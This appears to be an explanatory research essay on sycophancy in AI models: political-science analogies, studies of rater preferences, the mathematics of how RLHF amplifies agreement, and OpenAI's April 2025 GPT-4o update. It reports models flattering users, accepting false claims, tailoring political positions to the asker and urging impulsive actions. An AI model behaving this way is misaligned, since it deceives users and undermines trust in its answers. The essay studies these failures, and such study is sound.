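A politician who meets many groups in the same district can't count on keeping them apart. The political scientist Richard Fenno traveled with seventeen members of the House of Representatives around their districts. *U.S. House Members in Their Constituencies* (Fenno, 1977) describes each member's "home style" as a combination of how they divide their time and staff, present themselves, and explain what they do in Washington. In *Home Style*, the 1978 book from this research, Fenno treats consistency as a practical necessity because constituents won't form a clear picture of a member whose style keeps changing.

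Fenno also noted limits on explanation, citing interviews by John Kingdon in which members of Congress said they could explain one vote that went against their constituents' expectations, but not a string of them. He suggested, as a question for further research, that members might explain their work in different policy areas to different groups. A member could talk about foreign policy to one audience and farm prices to another, with a consistent style and without contradiction. Thirty years later, the senators' letters showed senators selecting what to say within a single issue.

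Politicians can also give every audience the same vague message. In *The Electoral Implications of Candidate Ambiguity*, Tomz and Van Houweling (2009) tested whether voters mind this. In August 2007 they asked 1,001 American adults how much the government should spend on services, using seven options from a large increase to a large decrease. Respondents then chose between two candidates. One named a single option, such as a medium increase. The other said only whether services should increase or decrease, not by how much.

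Across all the match-ups, respondents chose the vague candidate about as often as the precise one. The most informative cases were ties, in which the precise position and the middle of the vague range were equally far from what the respondent wanted. Vague candidates won 48% of ties without party labels and 56% with them, but the result depended heavily on the type of tie. When the respondent stood between the two candidates, 64% chose the vague one without labels and 62% with them. When the precise candidate stood exactly at the center of the vague candidate's range, only 32% chose the vague one without labels, and half did with them. Being vague therefore helped most when the voter stood between the two candidates, as voters usually do when the candidates are from different parties.

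To isolate the effect further, the researchers showed the same people the same match-up again, but gave the vague candidate a definite position at the center of the range. Vagueness gained an unlabeled candidate 0.8 percentage points and a party candidate 2.1, or 2.6 and 3.6 points in close match-ups. The estimates are imprecise, and the true effect for unlabeled candidates could be zero or slightly negative, so the experiment is stronger evidence that vagueness loses few votes than that it wins them.

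Party loyalty accounts for much of the apparent gain. Respondents guessed that a vague candidate of their own party stood about a third of a step closer to them than the middle of the range. They didn't misjudge the opposing party's candidate by as much in the other direction. A vague candidate gained 5.3 points among members of the candidate's own party and lost nothing among members of the other. Only eight people changed their votes in the own-party comparison, seven toward the vague candidate and one away, so the size of that gain is very uncertain.

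Real candidates are often vague in this way. Tomz and Van Houweling examined all 429 statements about future tax policy in the presidential and vice-presidential debates of 2007 and 2008, including the primaries. Just under half pointed to a single position on the scale. Another 41% gave a direction but no amount, and almost all the rest were even vaguer.

Later research gives candidates less reason to be ambiguous. In *Medicare for All, Some, or None?*, Simas ran a survey experiment on Kamala Harris's unclear position on health care before the 2020 election. Ambiguity gave Harris little or no advantage over two leading rivals for the Democratic nomination, and among some respondents it hurt her against Elizabeth Warren. It also lowered her standing relative to Donald Trump. On a London School of Economics blog, Cahill (2018) advised that year's House candidates to take clear, consistent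 positions to maximize their votes.

Vague answers can pass the check proposed earlier, which was to swap two users' answers and see whether anything important changes. If an assistant tells both a progressive and a conservative that taxes on the wealthy "should be fair and support a strong economy", the swap changes nothing, but the progressive may still read the answer as support for an increase and the conservative as support for a cut. An answer that sets out the arguments on each side also treats both users alike, but makes it much harder for each to imagine that the assistant agrees with them.

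### When the policy itself changes

The politicians described so far mostly kept their policies and changed what they said about them. Lawrence Jacobs and Robert Shapiro argue in *Politicians Don't Pander* (2000) that this is the usual pattern, and that politicians use polls less to choose policies than to find the words and arguments that will win support for policies they already want. A politician who works this way follows public opinion closely but gives the public little say over policy.

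Presidents do not seem to simply do what is popular. Canes-Wrone and Shotts (2004) studied 235 budget issues on which presidents acted between 1972 and 1999 and for which polls recorded what the public wanted. The president and the public agreed 51% of the time, according to a summary by Newswise, a press-release service.

The timing of presidents' agreement with the public is better evidence of their motives than the overall level of agreement. When the next election was far off, a president's approval rating was unrelated to whether he chose the popular policy. When it was near, presidents of average popularity followed opinion most, and a president was more likely to take an unpopular position the further his approval fell below 50% or rose above 60%. The model of an incumbent before an election predicts this pattern.

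This pattern is hard to explain if presidents merely share the public's views, because the president's views and the public's would have to converge just before close elections and separate again afterward. It still doesn't prove pandering in the strict sense, because a budget proposal and a poll don't show what the president believed.

Presidents and the public agreed more than 90% of the time on health, crime and Social Security, but only 32% of the time on defense spending and foreign aid. Shotts and other researchers call the first group "doorstep issues" because voters encounter them in daily life. Presidents may follow public opinion on these issues because voters would notice and punish them if they didn't. But people also know more about their own medical bills and neighborhoods than about foreign aid, so a president who defers to them on doorstep issues may be using good information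 as well as seeking votes.

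## What human raters reward

The models of pandering explain why a rater might favor answers that match her beliefs, but not how large the effect is. Some developers have published the comparisons they collect, so researchers can check whether the answers people chose agreed with the user more than the ones they rejected did.

### Predicting which answer wins

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested what had until then been mostly a hypothesis: that human feedback teaches models to agree. The researchers, nearly all at Anthropic, sampled 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, a set of comparisons that the company had released. They had GPT-4 compare the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, which was funnier, and which agreed better with the user's beliefs. A feature counted as +1 if answer A had more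 of it, −1 if B did, and 0 if they were alike. The researchers then looked for the weights that best predicted the raters' choices:

P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + w₂₃f₂₃))

This is the Bradley-Terry formula with the difference between two scores replaced by a weighted sum of features, where each *f* is a feature and each *w* is its weight. It correctly predicted 71.3% of the choices it had not been fitted to, about as many as a large reward model trained on the same data.

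No single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about six percentage points. Between two otherwise similar answers, that would raise one answer's chance from 50% to 56%, equivalent to a lead of a quarter of a point in reward. Matching the user's views was consistently among the strongest features, though an authoritative tone mattered more in some versions of the analysis. Truthfulness also helped, so the two effects work against each other when one answer agrees with the user and the other is more accurate.

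The agreement feature covered the user's preferences as well as beliefs and biases. If a vegetarian asks for dinner ideas, a lentil recipe matches the user's preferences better than a steak recipe, and a rater is right to prefer it. So this analysis shows that raters like agreement, but not whether they still like it when the user is wrong.

### A persuasive falsehood against a correction

To test that, Sharma and colleagues collected 266 misconceptions and wrote prompts in which a user states one and asks for a comment. They sorted the misconceptions into difficulty groups by the probability Claude 2 assigned to each being true. "Climate change is a hoax" was in the easiest group, and "it is dangerous to wake a sleepwalker" was in the hardest. Crowdworkers chose, without looking anything up, between an answer that explained the user's mistake and one that argued convincingly for the misconception.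 Five people judged each pair, for 1,330 comparisons in all.

The crowdworkers usually preferred the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder. Claude 2's reward model, trained on a mix of human and AI judgments, also sometimes preferred the false answer. It scored the false answer above the explained correction 45% of the time in the hardest group. Across all the misconceptions, it scored the false answer above a correction without reasons, such as "I don't think that's right", 95% of the time.

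These figures come from a severe test in which the researchers instructed a model to deceive, sampled 4,096 false answers for each misconception, and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. Raters rarely see falsehoods that polished in ordinary work. Some of the misconceptions are also debatable, such as the claim that we are in a sleep-loss epidemic, and Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that a few may be true.

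### How much of the agreement is warranted

Bhattacharjee and colleagues, working at Meta, distinguished warranted agreement from other agreement. They used a language model to label each user claim as valid, invalid, contested and so on, and to rate each answer on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. They applied this method to HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment. In Chatbot Arena, visitors to a public website compare answers from two models and vote. In Community Alignment, people in five countries compared four answers at a time.

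Each margin below is the share of comparisons in which raters preferred the more agreeable answer, minus the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one.

| | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred answer more agreeable | 35.5% | 28.4% | 15.8% |
| Equally agreeable | 39.6% | 51.8% | 69.8% |
| Preferred answer less agreeable | 24.9% | 19.8% | 14.3% |
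| **Margin, all claims** | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Margin, valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Margin, contested moral claims | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Margin, invalid moral claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

In all three collections, the two answers most often tied on agreeableness. When they differed, the more agreeable one won 59% of the time in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena and 52% in Community Alignment. The 59% is close to the 56% from the earlier study, although it isn't adjusted for the answers' other qualities.

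Part of raters' preference for agreement is sound. They often favored agreement by large margins when the user was right, and they tended to reject answers that challenged a valid claim. In Chatbot Arena, when only one of the two answers challenged a valid claim, voters picked the other 74% of the time. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data weaken the simple explanation that people teach models to flatter because they generally prefer agreement.

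Their most direct evidence is the margin for *inappropriate agreement*, which was only 2.3 points in HH-RLHF, 2.0 in Chatbot Arena and 0.1 in Community Alignment. These margins are small partly because in more than 80% of comparisons, either both answers agreed inappropriately or neither did. When only one did, raters picked it 58% of the time in HH-RLHF, 55% in Chatbot Arena and 50% in Community Alignment. In HH-RLHF, raters favored inappropriate agreement about as much as they favored agreement in general.

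Contested moral claims matter most for position-tailoring because they include many political questions. Bhattacharjee and colleagues say these claims should get a balanced answer, yet in all three collections the more agreeable answer had a larger advantage on them than on claims overall. The advantage on contested claims also depended on the user's attitude. When users seemed closed to disagreement, the advantage was about 19 points in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena and 6 in Community Alignment.

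The measurements are imprecise. Grading by two other language models also gave a positive overall margin in every collection, but any two graders picked the same answer as more agreeable, or both called a tie, in only 54% to 61% of pairs. Random grading errors would make the margins look smaller than they are.

The study also audits the labels without training a model on them, so it can't show how much a margin of this size would change a model's behavior. A small bias may grow during training. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also warn that when many claims in the data are valid, the labels may favor agreement for good reasons and still train a model to agree in general.

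### Who rates, and under which instructions

The collections differ most on invalid claims about morals and relationships. For these claims, the more agreeable answer had an advantage of 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and a disadvantage of 2.3 points in Community Alignment. In one example of a moral and interpersonal case, taken from the materials for testing the grader, a tenant whose landlord ignored black mold plans to use multiple accounts to ruin the landlord's ratings.

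Each reported slice contains more than 100 comparisons, but Bhattacharjee and colleagues don't give margins of error. A difference of two or three points could easily be due to chance in a slice with only slightly more than 100 comparisons. It is safer to conclude that Community Alignment's raters did not favor agreement on these claims than that they penalized it.

Visitors to Chatbot Arena could vote for whichever answer they personally liked, while HH-RLHF's crowdworkers were asked to pick the more helpful answer as if they had written the request themselves. Community Alignment recruited people for a project about differences in values, which may have led them to think about what a good answer should do. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that these setups encourage people to judge in different roles. If so, a developer could reduce the reward for agreement by changing the instructions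 or recruiting different raters.

But the collections also differ in content. Chatbot Arena has the largest share of users who seemed closed to disagreement, and Community Alignment has more claims about morals and about the users themselves, so the study can't separate the effect of the raters from that of the material they rated. Community Alignment's raters also didn't resist false claims everywhere. Among its American raters, the more agreeable answer had a 10-point advantage when the user made a false factual claim. Three of the study's authors also helped create Community Alignment, which is another reason to want an independent comparison.

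A cleaner test would give the same answers to different groups of raters, or give the same raters different instructions. The closest comparison in these data is within Chatbot Arena, where the preference for agreeable answers disappeared (a margin of −3.5 points) when users made invalid claims but seemed open to criticism. People who ask for criticism may reward it, or at least not punish it.

### Supporting the user or favoring one's own belief

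Shapira and colleagues show that if raters favor answers affirming the user's stance, the reward model will learn to score those answers higher. Raters can favor them for two reasons. Some may think a good assistant should support the user, even if they disagree with the user themselves. Others may prefer answers that match their own beliefs, as the evaluator in the worked example did. This second preference rewards agreement with the user only when the rater shares the user's belief.

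The difference matters for position-tailoring. Suppose 60% of raters are progressives who favor higher taxes on the wealthy, and 40% are conservatives who oppose them. Each rater sees a prompt that reveals the user's politics and compares two equally good answers, one for higher taxes and one against.

| How raters choose | Answer for higher taxes wins when the user is progressive | Answer for higher taxes wins when the user is conservative |
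|---|---|---|
| They rate strangers' prompts and pick their own side 70% of the time | 54% | 54% |
| They rate strangers' prompts and pick the user's side 70% of the time | 70% | 30% |
| They rate their own prompts and pick their own side 70% of the time | 70% | 30% |

Raters who judge answers to strangers' prompts by their own beliefs produce a slight slant toward higher taxes, and the slant is the same for every user. If the same raters judge answers to their own prompts this way, those on each side prefer answers that agree with them. A reward model trained on those choices can learn to score opposite answers highly for users with opposite views, even though no rater meant to reward flattery.

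This reasoning leads to the conjecture that people who rate answers to their own prompts will reward agreement more than people who rate answers to someone else's. In a related prediction, Sharma and colleagues expected the ratings in their misconception test to be more reliable because none of the raters was the user who held the mistaken belief.

The evidence for the conjecture is only suggestive. The large margin for invalid moral claims in Chatbot Arena fits it, since the site's voters are users judging answers for themselves. Experiments cited by Bhattacharjee and colleagues also fit it, because people in them preferred and trusted sycophantic advice about relationships. But across all claims, the margin was slightly larger in HH-RLHF, whose raters were only playing the part of the user. Researchers could test the conjecture by having the person who wrote a prompt and a stranger judge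 the same pair of answers.

If the conjecture is right, training on thumbs-up clicks calls for particular caution, because the clicks come from the people who asked the questions. Hired raters who judge strangers' questions would be a safer source on contested topics, though their shared beliefs could still lead the model to give every user the same slanted answer.

### Comfort, hedging and warmth

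Raters may also reward answers that make a user feel good without endorsing any claim. *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) studies this in personal advice. It defines social sycophancy as excessive protection of a person's "face", the self-image that person wants to maintain. Its test, ELEPHANT, covers several ways an answer can do this.

An early version of the work compared preferred and rejected answers to 1,404 requests for advice. The preferred answers offered more emotional validation and used more indirect language, such as tentative suggestions instead of plain instructions. They were no more likely than the rejected ones to accept the user's premise without question, or to recommend ways of coping when the situation called for action. A later version found more social sycophancy in preferred answers across four datasets, but Bhattacharjee and colleagues describe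 the differences as small.

In the early version, raters rewarded a gentler manner and showed no preference for weaker advice. Under Li and colleagues' rule, a comforting tone alone isn't sycophancy. But Cheng and colleagues found that models accepted the user's framing in 90% of their answers to advice questions, while humans did so in 60% of theirs. The preferences Cheng and colleagues measured don't explain that difference.

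In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) recorded the internal activity of three small open models when each was given answers that matched a user's stated opinion and answers that didn't. They used the average difference in each model's activity as a "sycophancy direction", a pattern for scoring other text. In the preference training data, the chosen answers scored higher on it than the rejected ones for all three models, so the comparisons favored this pattern.

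This measure may partly reflect warmth, because the datasets that scored highest tended to use words such as "pleased" and "glad". In an earlier stage, developers use example answers to teach a model to follow instructions. These answers contained the pattern about as strongly on average, and there were far more of them. After that stage but before any preference training, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they were after preference training. Raters can therefore favor agreement without being the main reason a model is agreeable.

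### How stable the ratings are

All these measurements treat a rater's choice as a real preference. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested this using "choice blindness", people's failure to notice that someone has switched the option they chose. Fifty participants compared pairs of AI answers and then explained their choices. Four times per person, the explanation page showed the rejected answer under the heading "You selected this response as the better one."

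Participants missed 91% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 missed all four. One participant compared two explanations of why Lucifer is called the morning star and chose the one that referred to the planet Venus. After the swap, the participant saw the other answer, which said that Lucifer was itself a planet, and praised it as specific and accurate.

The result casts doubt on the reasons raters give afterward, so asking them whether they chose an answer because it agreed with the user may not reveal much. It doesn't mean that 91% of ratings are wrong, because the participants made their choices before the swap. After the swap, they could no longer see the two answers side by side. Some explanations still fitted the original choice, which suggests that those people remembered something of it.

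The participants' choices matched the existing HH-RLHF labels only 56.1% of the time, when guessing would give 50%, which is a more direct sign of instability. Neither result shows a bias toward agreement, but unstable ratings could hide one. If half the ratings were random and the other half favored the more agreeable answer 62% of the time, the agreeable answer would win 56% overall. With enough comparisons, the random ratings would average out and the preference for agreement would remain.

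Unstable ratings are also hard to spot from a reward model's accuracy. Wu trained two reward models on HH-RLHF after randomly reversing some of the labels. Reversing 10% of them lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. Reversing about 16% halved the average gap in reward between preferred and rejected answers for one model, and reversing about 33% halved it for the other. Reversing labels on close calls did much more damage than reversing them on clear ones. As the labels became less reliable, the rewards depended more on answer length.

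## How training enlarges a small preference for agreement

A slight preference for agreeable answers among raters can become a strong one in the model trained on their ratings. Shapira and colleagues work out how far training pushes a model toward agreement, starting from the training target given earlier, which is the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model.

### How rewards change the mix of answers

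If training reached that target exactly, the new model would give each answer this probability:

new probability = old probability × e^(β × reward) / Z

Z is the average of e^(β × reward) across the starting model's answers, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 100%. In this idealized form, training makes some existing answers more common and others less common, but adds no new ones. The change in the odds between two answers depends only on the difference in their rewards. If one answer scores half a point more than another and β is 2, training multiplies the odds of the first over the second by e^(2 × 0.5), or about 2.7. Real training only approximates this, because the model's capacity and computing power are limited.

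The formula shows how a slight preference can grow. In HH-RLHF, matching the user's views could raise an answer's chance of winning to about 56%, which corresponds to 0.24 points of reward. Suppose a starting model agrees with users half the time and its answers are otherwise identical. With β at 1, the trained model agrees 56% of the time, the same share as in the raters' choices. This rises to 77% with β at 5 and 92% with β at 10. Shapira and colleagues use values of β from 1 to 100 in their own calculations.

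A developer can limit this growth by keeping β low, but the model then learns less from everything else that raters reward, including accuracy.

### One reward model, two audiences

The same arithmetic can shift a model's answers in opposite directions, depending on the asker's politics. Suppose a starting model supports higher taxes on the wealthy, the left position, in 70% of its answers, whoever asks. The reward model gives 1.0 to an answer that agrees with the asker's politics and 0.5 to one that disagrees, and β is 2.

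For a progressive, the left position has a weight of 0.7 × e^2, or 5.17, and the right position has a weight of 0.3 × e^1, or 0.82, so the left position's share of the total is about 86%. For a conservative, the rewards are reversed, so the left position has a weight of 0.7 × e^1, or 1.90, and the right position has a weight of 0.3 × e^2, or 2.22. The left position's share falls to about 46%.

| β | Left position when a progressive asks | Left position when a conservative asks |
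|---|---|---|
| 0 (no training) | 70.0% | 70.0% |
| 1 | 79.4% | 58.6% |
| 2 | 86.4% | 46.2% |
| 5 | 96.6% | 16.1% |
| 10 | 99.7% | 1.5% |

When β is 2, the tailoring is easy to miss. A researcher who asked the question once as each user would see the model side with both users 46% of the time, up from 21% before training. Measuring the change well would require repeating the question many times.

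The two audiences get different answers only because the reward depends on who is asking. If the left position earned a reward of 1.0 from everyone, both users would get it 86% of the time. Shapira and colleagues point out that raters who prefer whatever stance the prompt takes can favor opposite stances on the same topic, even when the training data cover both sides.

### When agreement increases

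The example is a case of a more general theorem. Take any behavior that can be scored on a bounded scale. Training changes its average level by this amount:

change = covariance of the behavior with e^(β × reward) / Z

The covariance is taken over the answers the starting model might give to one prompt. If answers that show more of the behavior tend to have larger weights, the covariance is positive and training increases the behavior. The proof doesn't depend on truth, so the behavior could be writing at length, apologizing or taking the left position on taxes. Shapira and colleagues apply the theorem to agreement with false claims, but it holds equally for questions of value.

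When an answer either shows the behavior or doesn't, the change becomes

p × (1 − p) × (average weight with the behavior − average weight without it) / Z

where p is how often the starting model shows the behavior and an answer's weight is e^(β × reward). For the progressive above, this is 0.7 × 0.3 × (7.39 − 2.72) / 5.99, a rise of 16 points. For the conservative, the two weights trade places and Z is 4.12, which gives a fall of 24 points.

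The factor p × (1 − p) is largest when the starting model is evenly split and close to zero when it nearly always gives the same answer. If the model had started out taking the left position 99% of the time, the same training would have left it at 99.6% for progressives and 97.3% for conservatives. A model that reliably states a fact is therefore hard to train away from it. Tailoring is probably easier on contested political questions, since a model is more likely to argue either side of them.

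If β is small, agreement increases when the *reward gap* is positive and decreases when it is negative. This gap is the average reward for answers that agree with the user minus the average reward for answers that don't. If the Bradley-Terry formula correctly describes the raters' choices, the gap equals the average log-odds that they pick an agreeing answer over a disagreeing one.

Because the gap is an average of log-odds, it can differ from a count of wins. Raters could choose the agreeing answer in most comparisons and the gap could still be negative, if a few agreeing answers were so bad that they almost always lost.

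The simple condition can also fail under stronger training. Suppose every agreeing answer scores 1, while 99% of corrections score 0 and the other 1% score 5. Agreeing answers then average 1 and corrections average only 0.05. Starting from an even split, agreement rises to 60% when β is 0.5, but it reaches only 52% when β is 1 and falls to 3% when β is 2, because the few excellent corrections outweigh everything else. A few flattering answers with very high scores could have the opposite effect.

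### Choosing the best of several answers

Shapira and colleagues derive a similar result for best-of-N, the method of sampling N answers and showing the one with the highest reward:

change = N × covariance of the behavior with U^(N − 1)

Here U is an answer's rank, measured as the share of the starting model's answers that score no higher. As N grows, the top-ranked answers get more weight.

In the tax example, agreeing answers always rank first. With four samples, a progressive has a 99% chance of getting the left position, because it loses only if all four samples take the right one. A conservative has a 24% chance of getting the left position, because all four samples must take it. A lead of 0.05 points for agreement would give the same figures as a lead of 0.5, because the ranking would not change. Real answers differ in many other ways, so a lead that small would often not change which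 one wins.

### Measuring the gap in real reward models

To see how common positive gaps are, Shapira and colleagues added user pressure to factual questions. In some prompts, the user suggests a wrong answer, for example by asking whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and adding, "I think the answer is Yes, but I'm really not sure." In other prompts, the user challenges the model's first answer and asks whether it is sure.

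For each prompt, the researchers had a model write 64 answers under instructions to support the user and 64 under instructions to put accuracy first. Three public reward models, all trained on human comparisons, then scored the answers. The answers written to support the user had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts. This share was similar for all three reward models, although the largest model was more than ten times the size of the smallest.

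On the other 60 to 70% of prompts, the corrections scored higher on average, so training against these reward models should usually make a model less likely to repeat a user's mistake. The danger is that training would make it more likely to do so on the remaining 30 to 40%.

The researchers then applied best-of-N selection to answers from a different model. As N increased, the selected answers agreed with the user more often on prompts with a positive gap and less often on prompts with a negative gap. The method partly guaranteed this result, because the same reward model sorted the prompts and picked the answers. Still, the result shows that a gap measured on one model's answers can predict how selection changes another model's answers. In a separate comparison, a model was more sycophantic after RLHF than before.

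The instructions may have made the gap look larger or smaller than it is. Answers written to support a user may sound more encouraging or more certain, and a reward model could be scoring that style instead of the agreement. The three reward models are small, and companies often use much larger private ones. The experiment also included no political questions.

### Tailoring before any human feedback

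The theorems explain how training on approval can increase tailoring, but tailoring may already exist when that training begins. *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022), an early study by Ethan Perez and colleagues at Anthropic, found that it did. The researchers gave models multiple-choice questions from users who first described their politics or their views on philosophy or language model research. The models tended to choose the answer that suited the user, such as a liberal answer for a user who seemed liberal.

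This tendency grew with model size, up to the largest model tested, at 52 billion parameters. RLHF did not reduce it and sometimes increased it, according to the summary in *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2023). It also appeared in models that had received no RLHF, which fits the possibility raised earlier that a model imitates how text by and for conservatives or progressives usually continues.

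The result did not hold for OpenAI's pretrained models. *OpenAI API base models are not sycophantic at any size*, a 2023 post on the forum LessWrong, reports putting the same questions about language-model research to OpenAI's models. The pretrained models matched the user's view only slightly more than half the time (53.7% for one called davinci), and larger ones did so no more often than smaller ones. Two later models with further training, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, were clearly sycophantic.

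Readers of the post suggested several reasons for the difference. One wondered whether Anthropic's "zero-step" models had already learned to act as a polite assistant, though the 2022 paper's wording suggested they had not. Another expected the result to depend on the training text and the prompt, since people often agree on some websites and argue on others.

Wei and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested PaLM models on questions from the 2022 study. Agreement with the user rose by 19.8% when the model grew from 8 billion to 62 billion parameters, and by another 10% at 540 billion. Instruction tuning, in which a model learns from examples of tasks and good answers, made the smallest model repeat the user's opinion 26% more often, even though it involved no reward for approval. The researchers suspect that the examples never taught the model to distinguish a user's opinions from a user's instructions.

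Most of the instruction-tuned models rejected statements such as "1 + 1 = 956446" almost every time when asked neutrally, but tended to accept them when the user claimed to be a mathematics professor who agreed. In preliminary tests, though, Wei and colleagues found no significant sycophancy in ChatGPT or Google's Bard, which had received more training than the models in the main experiment.

These models are all several generations old, so their rates of agreement are weak evidence about current ones. But the results do show that a model can tailor its answers before it is trained on approval. More recently, Yang and colleagues also found that most of the sycophancy was present before preference training.

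Sharma and colleagues studied sycophancy during the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2. The model was already somewhat sycophantic at the start. As training went on, it increasingly adjusted its feedback on a text to whether the user liked it, and it became more likely to repeat a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. But when the researchers used the same reward model for best-of-N sampling from an earlier Claude model, the responses repeated such mistakes less often.

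The covariance theorem allows both outcomes, since the effect of a reward depends on the starting model's answers and on the prompts. Sharma and colleagues conclude more narrowly from the training run that a reward model that strongly penalized sycophancy should have removed it. They also altered the reward model's input so that the user appeared to ask for truthful answers. Best-of-N then consistently selected less sycophantic answers than with the unaltered input.

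### Changing only the grading criteria

A stronger test of cause and effect is to train the same model several times and change only what earns reward. Bhattacharjee and colleagues did this with an AI judge in place of human raters. They picked 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, that seemed likely to make a judge favor sycophantic answers. These came from a list of 3,602 values that other researchers had identified in real conversations with AI. Claude Opus, one of Anthropic's models, then wrote grading criteria for each of the 20.

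The request to Claude did not mention sycophancy, but some of the criteria rewarded it. The supportiveness criteria favored answers that "validate" users' views. Under the social harmony criteria, the judge was supposed to reward answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong."

For each value, the researchers trained one copy of Llama 3.2 3B, a small model from Meta, with criteria that emphasized the value and another with criteria that emphasized its opposite. After 1,000 training steps, the first group agreed inappropriately in 39.88% of test answers and the second in 36.93%, a difference of 2.95 points. A model trained with neutral criteria did so in 37.89%, so emphasizing the value added about 2 points.

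The difference was small, but it was in the same direction for all 20 values and grew steadily with training, from 0.34 points after 10 steps to 1.07 after 250 and 1.66 after 500. Supportiveness had the largest effect, nearly 6 points. Since the paired runs differed only in the criteria, this is good evidence that a reward favoring agreement can increase it.

But the researchers had chosen these values to maximize the effect. When they tried 20 values at random, some increased inappropriate agreement and others reduced it. The experiment shows that well-meant instructions to a judge can increase inappropriate agreement, but not how often this happens in commercial training.

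### Agreement as a side effect of warmth

Raters may also encourage agreement by rewarding another trait that tends to accompany it. In the early version of the study by Cheng and colleagues, raters favored comforting answers but did not favor weaker advice. Training on that preference could still weaken a model's advice if the model learns to agree with users as it learns to comfort them.

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, found evidence of a link between warmth and sycophancy. They took 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations and had GPT-4o make them warmer without changing the meaning or facts. They then trained five models, including GPT-4o, to imitate the rewritten replies, without using ratings or a reward model.

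The warm models gave wrong answers 7.4 percentage points more often than the originals on questions about medicine, general knowledge, common falsehoods and conspiracy theories. The difference was 11 points when the user stated a mistaken belief, and 12.1 points when the user also expressed an emotion.

To check whether any retraining would have had this effect, the researchers trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style. Those models' error rates ranged from 13 percentage points lower than the originals' to 3 points higher. The warm models did about as well as before on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except for the smallest, which lost 8.6 points on one test. So the warm models had mostly kept their abilities but used them less reliably in conversation.

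One possible reason is that the models had learned from human writing to soften or avoid the truth when being kind, as people often do. The definition of warmth may also have contributed, since it included "validating language," which is close to agreement. Either way, the experiment shows a second route from approval to sycophancy, in which raters who want only a kinder tone might get a model that is also less willing to correct people. Ibrahim and colleagues tested mainly questions with a known answer, so it is still unclear whether warmth also makes a model shift its political positions.

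### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o showed what can happen when several changes of this kind are combined. The company began sending the update to ChatGPT users on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. The new version flattered users and also validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them toward impulsive actions. On Sunday night, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model before a conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

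In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the first of two explanations it published, OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. As a result, the model's answers were "overly supportive but disingenuous."

OpenAI's second explanation, dated May 2, gave more detail about the training. The company combines several reward signals, including whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, along with changes to the use of memory and newer data. Each change had looked like an improvement when tested alone. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check."

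Under the reward-gap condition, changing the weights on two signals can reverse the effect of training on agreement. Suppose the main signal scores corrections 0.3 points above agreement, and users' clicks favor agreement by 0.5 points. If the main signal has 80% of the weight and the clicks 20%, corrections lead by 0.14 points and training reduces agreement. With the same scores but equal weights, agreement leads by 0.10 points and training increases it.

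OpenAI's tests before the release missed the problem. Its standard evaluations looked good, but none of those used to decide on a launch measured sycophancy. In a trial with a small share of users, people seemed to like the new version. Some of the company's expert testers said the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, though they were more concerned with its tone and style than with sycophancy. OpenAI chose to rely on the favorable numbers over the testers' impressions. It later described this as "the wrong call" and said it would add tests for sycophancy to its launch process.

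The user trial was a poor safeguard because it relied on the same kind of evidence as the new reward. If people click thumbs-up on answers that agree with them, a more agreeable model will do well in both training and the trial. A test of whether the answers were right, or whether they changed with the user's opinion, would have been more independent.

The incident is weaker evidence about the effect of thumbs-up data alone. OpenAI called its account an early assessment, said only that user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift, and did not publish a comparison with a model trained without the thumbs-up data. In neither account did OpenAI mention the model giving people different political answers, so the incident shows excessive validation in a widely used product, not tailoring of positions to users.

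In its first account, OpenAI also promised to give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. Having users judge a chatbot's advice later could help. In Maskin and Tirole's model, officials have less reason to choose a popular but wrong action when voters are likely to learn the results before judging the officials. The same would hold for a chatbot only if users had learned whether its advice was good before they judged it.

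## How a model works out who is asking

Training can reward opposite answers for a progressive and a conservative, but a model can give them only if its input differs between the two users. Users sometimes reveal their politics directly, through an identity cue ("I'm a conservative") or an opinion cue ("the rich already pay too much"). Their wording can also hint at their politics without any self-description, as when someone asks about the "death tax" instead of the estate tax, or asks why politicians keep punishing success. *Framing the Narrative* therefore tests contested terms, loaded premises and user biographies separately.

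Even remarks with no political content can change an answer. Yan, Wu and Le (2026), in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, used GPT-4o to write matched conversations. In one version, the user's remarks included cues associated with a race, gender or age group, such as a Kwanzaa celebration or the slang "no cap", but never named the group. The other version had neutral remarks instead, and both ended with a request for five films. Cues associated with Black people and with children significantly changed the recommendations of all five models in the study, while cues associated with white people had no significant effect on any of them.

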